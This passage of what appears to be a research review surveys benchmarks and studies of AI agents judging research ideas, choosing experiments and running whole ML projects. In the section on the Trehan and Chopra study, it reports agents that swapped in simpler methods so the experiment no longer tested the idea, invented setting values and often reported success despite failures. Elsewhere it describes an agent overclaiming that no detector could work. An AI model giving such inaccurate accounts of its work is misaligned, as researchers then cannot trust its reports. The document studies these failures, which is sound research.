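Zhong and colleagues used a blind expert review to test whether AI proposals that resemble no human paper are good ideas that people have missed. Those proposals were rated worst. AI proposals overall came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The models seem able to find topics that interest researchers but less able to turn them into ideas worth trying.

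### TASTE and agreement with experts

An agent can produce many bad ideas and still be useful if it can recognise the good ones. In the 2024 study it could not do so, as the best automatic judge agreed with the human reviewers only 53% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that language models gave almost every hypothesis a moderately high score, while human experts scored weak ones harshly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tested newer models on proposals in AI safety, the study of how to understand and reduce risks from AI. It covers one part of research taste, choosing among problems and plans on paper.

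To make the labels, Baig and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by human researchers and infer questions that might have led to them. They checked these questions, added some of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring the proposals for each question. The scorers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

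A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with that researcher's preference.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The labels and scores agreed 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before the discussions and filters, agreement was 53%.

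Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, narrowly above chance, and the other models were statistically no better than guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. More reasoning might help, since Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, but none of the other four models improved with effort in both formats of the test, and 92 pairs are too few to be sure.

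Part of the problem was that when both proposals answered the same question, the models focused on how well each one answered it, even though the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

A model that scored high on TASTE could replace a colleague's first opinion on clear cases. The score would show little about close calls, because the filters removed them. It would also not show that the experts were right, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

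The recorded discussions show why experts disagree. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. In 23%, the experts had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but disagreements about priorities have no correct answer for a model to learn.

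### Predicting whether an idea will work

Experimental results provide a firmer test of research ideas than opinions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench competitions, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models predicted the new score from the existing code and its score, the idea and the new code.

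Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half of their variation with the real results. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and an R² of 0.13. All five models underestimated the size of the big changes.

The three strongest models did better when they reasoned more. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The two weakest models barely improved. Only Astra's gain was clearly larger than the noise, though Opus 5.5's came close.

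Bansal and colleagues also work out what such predictions are worth to someone who can run only one idea out of many. If predictions and results follow a simple bell-curve model, then

expected gain from the model's first choice = √R² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this comes to 59% of the best possible gain at low effort and 70% at maximum effort. A lab could use the predictions to decide what to run first, but would still need to run the experiments.

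The gains are smaller when such a judge works inside a whole research agent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. This raised the average score on a set of machine learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the judge could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

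### rTaste: small experiments from new papers

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested all three abilities together. He gave six models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that almost nobody had followed them up. Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments that might show whether a direction deserved a larger study. It did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies with separate roles. For each experiment, the model set a passing threshold in advance and estimated the chance that the result would meet it. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then ran all the experiments, each for at most 45 minutes on one A100 chip.

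Language models also judged the experiments. Three of them decided whether an experiment was sound, meaning that it followed its plan and gave a valid test, and rated its value from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as valuable. An experiment counted as new if neither of two other judges found close earlier work. It counted as non-obvious if at least two of three reviewers thought that few or none of ten researchers would suggest it and that the paper had not already mentioned it.

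Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond checking or explaining the original paper.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone / team) | Non-obvious and beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 of 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 of 70 |
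| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 of 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 of 70 |

The four larger models produced similar numbers of worthwhile experiments, but of different kinds. Astra and Sol designed experiments that departed further from the paper and had stricter tests, which the sound experiments passed 25% of the time. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, and their experiments passed 52% of the time. The models' ideas also overlapped. For one paper, all four started with the same experiment, both alone and in teams.

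The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. A model's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the first experiment the model had written down worked about as well. The models' forecasts were also not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans. Reading the code and searching the literature had apparently not helped the models predict their own results.

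The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better. Two of the three models that judged value were among the six tested. Every model ran at maximum effort, so the results don't show that reasoning alone caused the differences between them.

### Training models to judge and plan

Reasoning models may judge research ideas poorly because of their training rather than weak reasoning. They learn mostly from tasks with checkable answers, and research ideas seldom have such answers. Several teams have looked for substitutes in scientific records.

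*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals from thousands of published papers, along with a rubric for each goal listing ten requirements that a good plan should meet. Qwen3-30B wrote plans for these goals, and an unchanged copy of it graded them using the rubrics, which the writer could not see. The grades served as rewards in training. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. The grader could reason no better than the writer could before training, so the improvement must have come largely from the information in the rubrics. The trained model still did worse than GPT-5-Thinking.

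Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would receive more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In computer science alone, GPT-5.4 Thinking was more accurate, with 87.5% against 83.5%. It may have had an advantage, since the papers dated from 2024 or earlier and a model from 2026 could have learned which became well known.

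The largest gap between trained and untrained models comes from outside machine learning. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had models read short research pitches and predict which of four tiers of journal had published the work. In management research, 11 leading reasoning models averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6%. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on about 4,500 past decisions, got 59.2%.

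In all eight fields Gong and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 was no more accurate with high reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off. Training a model to reason before answering worked less well than training it directly on the answers.

Expert ratings can serve the same purpose. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on ratings from over 5,000 scientists. The model predicted the scientists' preferences up to 27% better than existing judge models did, and better than one reviewer's ratings predict another's.

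These results support the view that models judge ideas badly partly because they lack the right training signal. Weak reasoning alone would not explain why small models overtake much larger reasoning models after a little training on past decisions. But the trained models learned to predict journals, citations and ratings, which also depend on fashion and on how well a study turned out. None of the three studies shows that a model trained this way would choose ideas that work more often.

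Reasoning seems to help more when a model can work out the answer from the information it is given, as with the code changes in the study by Bansal and colleagues, than when the answer depends on what a group of people tends to prefer. If so, better reasoning would improve the filtering of concrete, testable ideas sooner than the choice of research directions.

The most relevant training signal would be whether an idea worked, but each label requires an experiment. In a 2026 study, Si and colleagues used experimental results as the reward for a model that proposes ideas. The average idea got better, but the best ones did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

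## Tests of choosing experiments and interpreting results

After settling on an idea, a researcher still has to decide which experiments to run, in what order, and what each result means. These decisions determine how many runs a project needs. TASTE, the benchmark from Baig and colleagues, compares models with expert opinion. TasteVal instead scores a model's decisions by the results of the experiments it chose.

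### Eight problems and 24 experts

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn have the tested model, called the Researcher, direct experiments that a fixed coding agent carries out. They keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks involve text and images and include selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

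One task was published but left out of the test. The Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts new text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating each Zulu page more than four times. The Researcher has to work out how much repetition helps and how strictly to filter the pages. It sees a validation score after each experiment, but its final score comes from a hidden test set.

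The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The 20 main models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task.

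Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier (the expert's compute divided by the model's) at the weaker attempt's final score. The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget. They then take the geometric mean over attempts and tasks. For example, a model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would have an overall multiplier of √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

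| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, expert = 1 | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
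| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |

In the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The experiment counts are not quite comparable because Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

### What 2.3x means for one compute budget

Suppose the best expert needs the full 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score. At 2.3x, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 chip-hours, with a 95% interval of 9 to 35.

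The same gain would cut the time spent on runs in the first section's imaginary 100-hour project from 40 hours to 17.4, without faster chips. The whole project would then be 1.29 times as fast. If coding were already ten times as fast, the same saving would raise the overall speed-up from 1.46x to 2.18x.

The multiplier applies to serial compute, meaning one chip running one experiment at a time. It means the same hardware finishes in half the time, rather than needing half the hardware to finish in the same time. A longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

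The 2.3x figure compares time, not the quality of results. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% higher than the best experts'. The two figures can differ this much because progress slows as a run goes on. For example, an expert might reach 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spend another 20 on the last 5%. A model scoring about 5% higher at every point would match the expert's final score at hour 20 instead of hour 40, which gives a multiplier of two.

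This also helps explain why the trends differ so much. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The newer models would help a lab a lot in reaching a known level of performance sooner, but much less in getting the best possible result from a fixed budget.

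A run directed by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run directed by an expert cost $9,123, including the expert's pay. Each run could use up to $100 of chip time, about a third of the cost with Opus 5.5 and about 1% with an expert. Once a model makes the decisions, most of the time is spent running experiments. Across all the models, the median run took 48 hours from start to finish, up to 40 of them chip time.

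### How far the result carries

The Researcher is given a problem and a reliable way to measure progress, but researchers at the frontier often have neither. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks to hide from the Researcher both the validation scores and how the Coder would compute the score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts' results came from the easier version, so comparing them with the models on the same version might favour the models more.

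The runs are also small, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. A lab testing a change for a large model may wait days for a result and may not be able to afford to repeat the test.

The human baseline for each task is the best score from about three people. This is a higher standard than a typical expert's score, but one person's single attempt could also have gone unusually well or badly. The multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, so a different set of eight tasks could have produced a quite different average. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. Once a model beats the expert's best score, a direct comparison can't measure how far ahead it is. They therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, which adds some uncertainty.

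Cheating looks like a weaker explanation, because an auditing model checked every run for it, with human confirmation, and found none in the official submissions of the current frontier models. Splitting the work between two agents does not seem to distort the scores much either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it also did its own coding.

The models succeeded mostly by combining and tuning known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 official submissions with the existing literature, and it found none with a new structural component. The experts' submissions were similar. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components, and 8% changed a component. TasteVal shows that the models can search efficiently among known methods. It doesn't show whether they could find a new direction, because forty chip-hours may be too little for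 anyone to invent much.

### More thinking and fewer experiments

Changing the effort setting of one model gives the clearest evidence that reasoning itself saves compute. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. On six tasks, the variant that kept the model thinking between experiments was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. This variant cost 53% more money. In these runs the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early.

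Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four tasks, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the next validation score. They divided each error by the typical change between scores in that run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. Because of random variation between runs, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two values. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

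### Choosing the next step in real work

Anthropic has tested similar decisions in its own researchers' work. It picked 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher took a detour that delayed the session before it got back on track. Several Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

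Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. All the models were tested on the same moments, so the rise suggests that newer ones propose better steps, or at least steps that a Claude judge prefers.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the average win rate would be 42%. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so a suggestion could look wise because it avoided a mistake that was obvious afterwards.

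The test still resembles a useful task, because the model's advice might help a researcher who was about to waste an afternoon, and one with a good plan could ignore it. But it is hard for researchers to know which situation they are in before they have the result.

Models can also diagnose failures when they can test one cause at a time. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one environment setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days of work, but this is a single success that the company chose to report. GPT-5, by contrast, scored 2% on OpenAI's debugging problems, though Claude was a newer model and could run its own tests.

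### Telling an improvement from luck

Two training runs of the same code can give different scores because each starts from a different random seed, which affects details such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In the strongest human runs in TasteVal, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement seen in only one training run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. They chose tasks with little noise in the scoring, so this weakness may matter more on tasks with noisier scores.

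In some areas of machine learning the noise is very large. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that one training update for an agent gave success rates from 0% to 86% across five seeds. If each version runs n times, the true gain is Δ and the standard deviation between seeds is σ, a bell-curve model gives

chance that the measured gain has the wrong sign = Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With the study's σ of about 0.3, a real gain of 7.7 percentage points would look like a loss 43% of the time after one run of each version. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 82 runs of each. For a gain of 20 points, about 12 would be enough. Careful analysis can therefore call for more compute in the short run, although it also prevents a lab from building on an improvement that isn't real.

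Software can enforce some of this care without a better model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents works from one shared best solution, so accepting a lucky result would distort every later comparison. The software estimates the standard deviation σ between runs of the same code. It accepts a gain larger than 2σ at once, repeats the run with a second seed if the gain is positive but smaller, and rejects everything else. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the agent's software similarly measures the noise before counting any improvement, then retests the best result on new seeds.

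*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts using different models and instructions reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that adding more agents did not produce agreement. A lab can use many agents to see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of method, but someone still has to decide which method fits the question.

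### Finding flaws in an experiment

A repeated experiment can still give the wrong answer if its design is flawed. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such flaws before anyone runs the experiment. They had a language model rewrite experiments from prominent machine learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words each. They then made a second version of each proposal with one methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Some flaws gave one method more tuning than another. The most common kind changed a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which caused the result.

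The benchmark has 1,858 pairs. A model sees the two versions of a proposal in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the sound one both times. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while random guessing would score 25%. When models scored one proposal at a time, as a reviewer normally would, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

More reasoning effort improved every model Ebadian and colleagues tested, with smaller gains at the higher settings. The choice of model mattered more. Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best.

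In many of the errors, models named the flaw but then dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's excuse for it. They also treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. Accuracy rose when the prompt stated that one design was flawed, and rose again when it named the type of flaw. This suggests that models have learned many of the relevant principles but often misjudge which problem matters most.

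These scores are hard to compare with a researcher's because the study did not measure how well people do unaided. Graduate-level reviewers checked a sample and estimated that 86% of the pairs contain a real and serious flaw, so even an excellent judge might disagree with some of the answers. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that were easy for several models. But a real proposal may have several weaknesses, and it comes with no corrected copy for comparison.

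Models do better at finding familiar flaws. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested noticed that a published gesture-recognition study had not kept its training and test data properly separate. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, which a language model could examine only by querying them. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A fixed script found all 24, so a lab may not need a reasoning model for errors it already knows to look for.

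### When the conclusion ignores the data

A model can reach a correct conclusion without using the experiment's data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by making two altered versions of the data behind 18 biology questions, one in which the evidence for the answer was missing and one in which it pointed to a different answer. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they got 83% right with no data. In only 41% of cases did they answer correctly on the original data and respond properly to both changes.

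In one case, Zhang and Li deleted a gene from the data and asked which gene identifies a certain cell type. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this. A biologist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established facts, though most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

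The agents could analyse the data when they had no prior expectation about the answer. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. A model could make a similar mistake in machine learning if it expects a popular method to help and reads an ambiguous result as confirmation. A new experiment has no memorised answer, which should reduce the problem, but researchers often run one because they expect a certain result. Hiding from the model which scores belong to which method would be a simple precaution.

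### Where agents waste compute

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use their compute budgets on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. They ran two agent systems, AIDE and ML-Master, with the small model GPT-5-mini. Each system keeps a tree of programs and tries to improve or repair them along separate branches. Each system made ten runs per task, and each run had two hours on 22 processor cores.

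| Failure | Change to the software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Branches repeat the same bugs | A shared list of errors and fixes | Gold medals rose from 22 to 38 for AIDE and from 18 to 29 for ML-Master, out of 90 runs each |
| Settings stay untuned | Instructions and search rewards for tuning | AIDE's average score rose on seven of nine tasks; the rewards could make ML-Master worse |
| The search explores too little | A better rule for choosing branches | AIDE's runs with no result fell from 33 to 15 out of 90 |
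| Data analysis doesn't affect later decisions | None tested | AIDE let a planted analysis affect its choice of data features in 5% of cases |

The repeated bugs did the most harm. In AIDE, 46% of the programs hit an error that another branch had already hit in the same run. One run on predicting rainfall kept using an outdated setting in a software library, so only 2 of its 74 programs worked. With the shared list, 31 of 39 programs worked, and the agent had time to move from a single model to a combination of three. Its score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.875 to 0.952.

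The gains from tuning are less clear. On the task with the largest gain, only six of AIDE's ten original runs produced a valid result, with an average score of 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, and adding the reported gain of 0.388 gives exactly 0.969. Similar arithmetic accounts for the gains on three other tasks. On these tasks, the instructions seem to have helped mainly by preventing failed runs, and there is little sign that they produced better-tuned models. In ML-Master, the rewards for tuning led the agent towards code that crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the cause, so it kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

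To improve exploration, Au and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing a budget between uncertain options. Each branch starts with a uniform distribution over its possible quality, written Beta(1, 1). The software draws a random value for every branch and expands the one with the highest. If the resulting program earns a reward r between 0 and 1, the distribution's parameters become

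α + r and β + (1 − r)

A branch that keeps failing gets lower draws and less compute. This made runs more reliable but barely improved the best scores, partly because the model often wrote nearly the same program on different branches.

To test for the last failure, Au and colleagues gave the agents a deliberately misleading analysis of the data. The agents' results did not get worse, and AIDE acknowledged the analysis in only 21% of cases. But the agents' standard instructions were not to analyse the data, and ignoring a bad analysis is sometimes the right decision. A test with a useful analysis would show more clearly whether the agents were overlooking useful information.

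Better software accounted for all the compute recovered in this study, since the language model never changed. Results from other scientific fields seem to conflict with this. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, with models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and differences in the surrounding software for 1.5%. According to a language model that labelled the agents' steps, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26%.

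The two findings are compatible because Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general-purpose ways of giving a model tools, while Au and colleagues found and repaired specific faults. TasteVal shows that better models also save compute, because a newer Researcher working with the same Coder needs far fewer chip-hours. But if each branch starts without the others' results, the model has no record of their errors and cannot avoid repeating them, however well it reasons. Au and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini because a frontier model would have cost about ten times as much per token, so they could not show how much a stronger model would still gain from the shared list.

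## Whole research projects run by AI agents

Agents that do well on each stage separately can still fail at a whole project, because a mistake at one stage spoils the next. If each of the four stages succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. Several teams have given agents complete machine learning projects and recorded where the agents went wrong.

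### Four attempts at a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an attempt to produce research papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outlines. Claude Code, running models from 2025, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The agents formed ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked those papers' authors for their views, then pursued four of the ideas.

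| Project | Where it ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in a card game | Coding | The agent kept going back to an outdated software library and wrote only a simplified skeleton |
| Planning in an unpredictable environment | Evaluation | The agent dropped the planned search method, and the test was too easy to separate the new method from the old |
| Training a model of an environment without reconstructing every pixel | Evaluation | An error in the baseline led to one simplification after another |
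| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) from inconsistent answers | Finished paper | The detection method failed, and the paper explained why |

The experts had some reservations but thought the three unsuccessful ideas were worth testing. Most of the problems arose later, when the work became difficult. In the planning project, an hour of training completed less than 1% of the steps. The agent treated this delay as an error to fix and switched to a simpler method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift.

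The agents also fell back on old defaults from their training data, even when the instructions named a newer library. As projects grew longer, they lost context: they made up values for settings the plan had already specified and misremembered functions they had written earlier. Their experimental design was also weak. They ran the planning experiment with a single random seed, and in one case they went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its published level. Despite these problems, they often reported that they had succeeded.

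People stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down the claims in the finished paper. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to a conference that required AI first authors. Trehan and Chopra changed their system as they went, so they can't tell which changes made the fourth attempt work.

### Knowing the idea is not enough

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym*, a benchmark that covers the whole research loop and scores it automatically. They took five prominent conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept its data, scoring code and baselines. The agent has to beat the baselines with a method of its own. An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours, $10 for the model and one A100 chip per attempt.

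The agent beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the required experiments. In the successful attempt, on explaining predictions from time series, it scored higher than the paper's own method on one measure (0.589 against 0.463) but lower on the other (0.525 against 0.602). Scores stopped rising after about nine hours, and giving the best attempts another 12 hours and $10 did not help.

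Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of the missing method to find out whether ideas or execution held it back. The agent still beat none of the baselines. On a reinforcement learning task, its plan matched the idea, but its program never generated the data it was supposed to learn from, and the final score was under 2% of the paper's. The researchers conclude that execution was the bigger obstacle. The hint seemed to help on one task, about materials science texts, where the agent reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% in its best attempt without the hint. One attempt per task is too few to tell whether the hint helped or the agent got lucky.

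The agent's own ideas were also narrow. More than 20 attempts to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones all used variations on the same method.

Some of the strangest failures happened during long training runs. One Claude Code agent kept checking a log file for about eight hours after training had crashed. It noticed the file had stopped changing but decided the output was delayed. The GPT-5 agent did worse when it got a tool for running experiments in parallel. It once cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were still empty.

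### Six days and $3,000

ResearchGym works only where a program can score the result. For more open-ended research, some developers submit their agents' papers to peer review, but agents produce papers with little effort, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Automatic reviewers are a poor substitute because their scores barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones, which makes them little help in judging an agent's paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), rejected human papers got an average score of 5.34, accepted ones 5.59, and papers by Claude Code 5.45.

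In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The judges who graded the results were better qualified because they had helped write those papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

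For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model and separate credits for chips. It could get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) gives the exact sums for the first two runs.

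| Run | Money spent | Use of time |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, Opus 4.8 | $1,130 | Planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5 |
| Tables, Opus 4.8 | $1,235 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one |
| Tables, GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 | Ran out of money after about two days, with nearly 100 hours left |

The Opus agents handled the engineering without human help, except with one bug in their agent software. They repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original researchers had started with, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. On the second question, the agent tried a few detectors that failed, then claimed that no such detector could work.

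The agents' reviewer found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and it never accepted a draft. The agents needed a better experiment or a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A good critic might still be useful for choosing between papers, but this study can't show that the reviewer was a good critic, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

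Changing the scaffold helped only a little. Agents explored too briefly in pilot runs, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough. Both research agents still settled early. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, but it gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. The scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. This prevented early stopping, but the agent then spent most of its money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for the paper.

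More reasoning did help, but the main failures remained. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 ran without reasoning, skimmed the literature, and wrote papers too poor to send to the experts. With extra-high reasoning, both the literature review and the writing improved. The scaffold also changed between the pilots and the main runs, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their interpretation.

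### Adapting known methods

Projects like these are expensive to grade, so the samples are tiny. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave up some realism for a much larger sample of 756 runs, in which seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times. Each task starts from a working but poor solution, such as a slow program or a weak model, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Its progress is scored automatically, so the researchers could score three parts of the process separately.

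| Part of the process | What the score measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | How quickly and how far the agent's chosen directions raise the result | 0.47–0.61 |
| Execution | Whether its changes run and give correct results | 0.88–0.97 |
| Feedback control | Whether it keeps its best version and recovers from setbacks | 0.77–0.93 |

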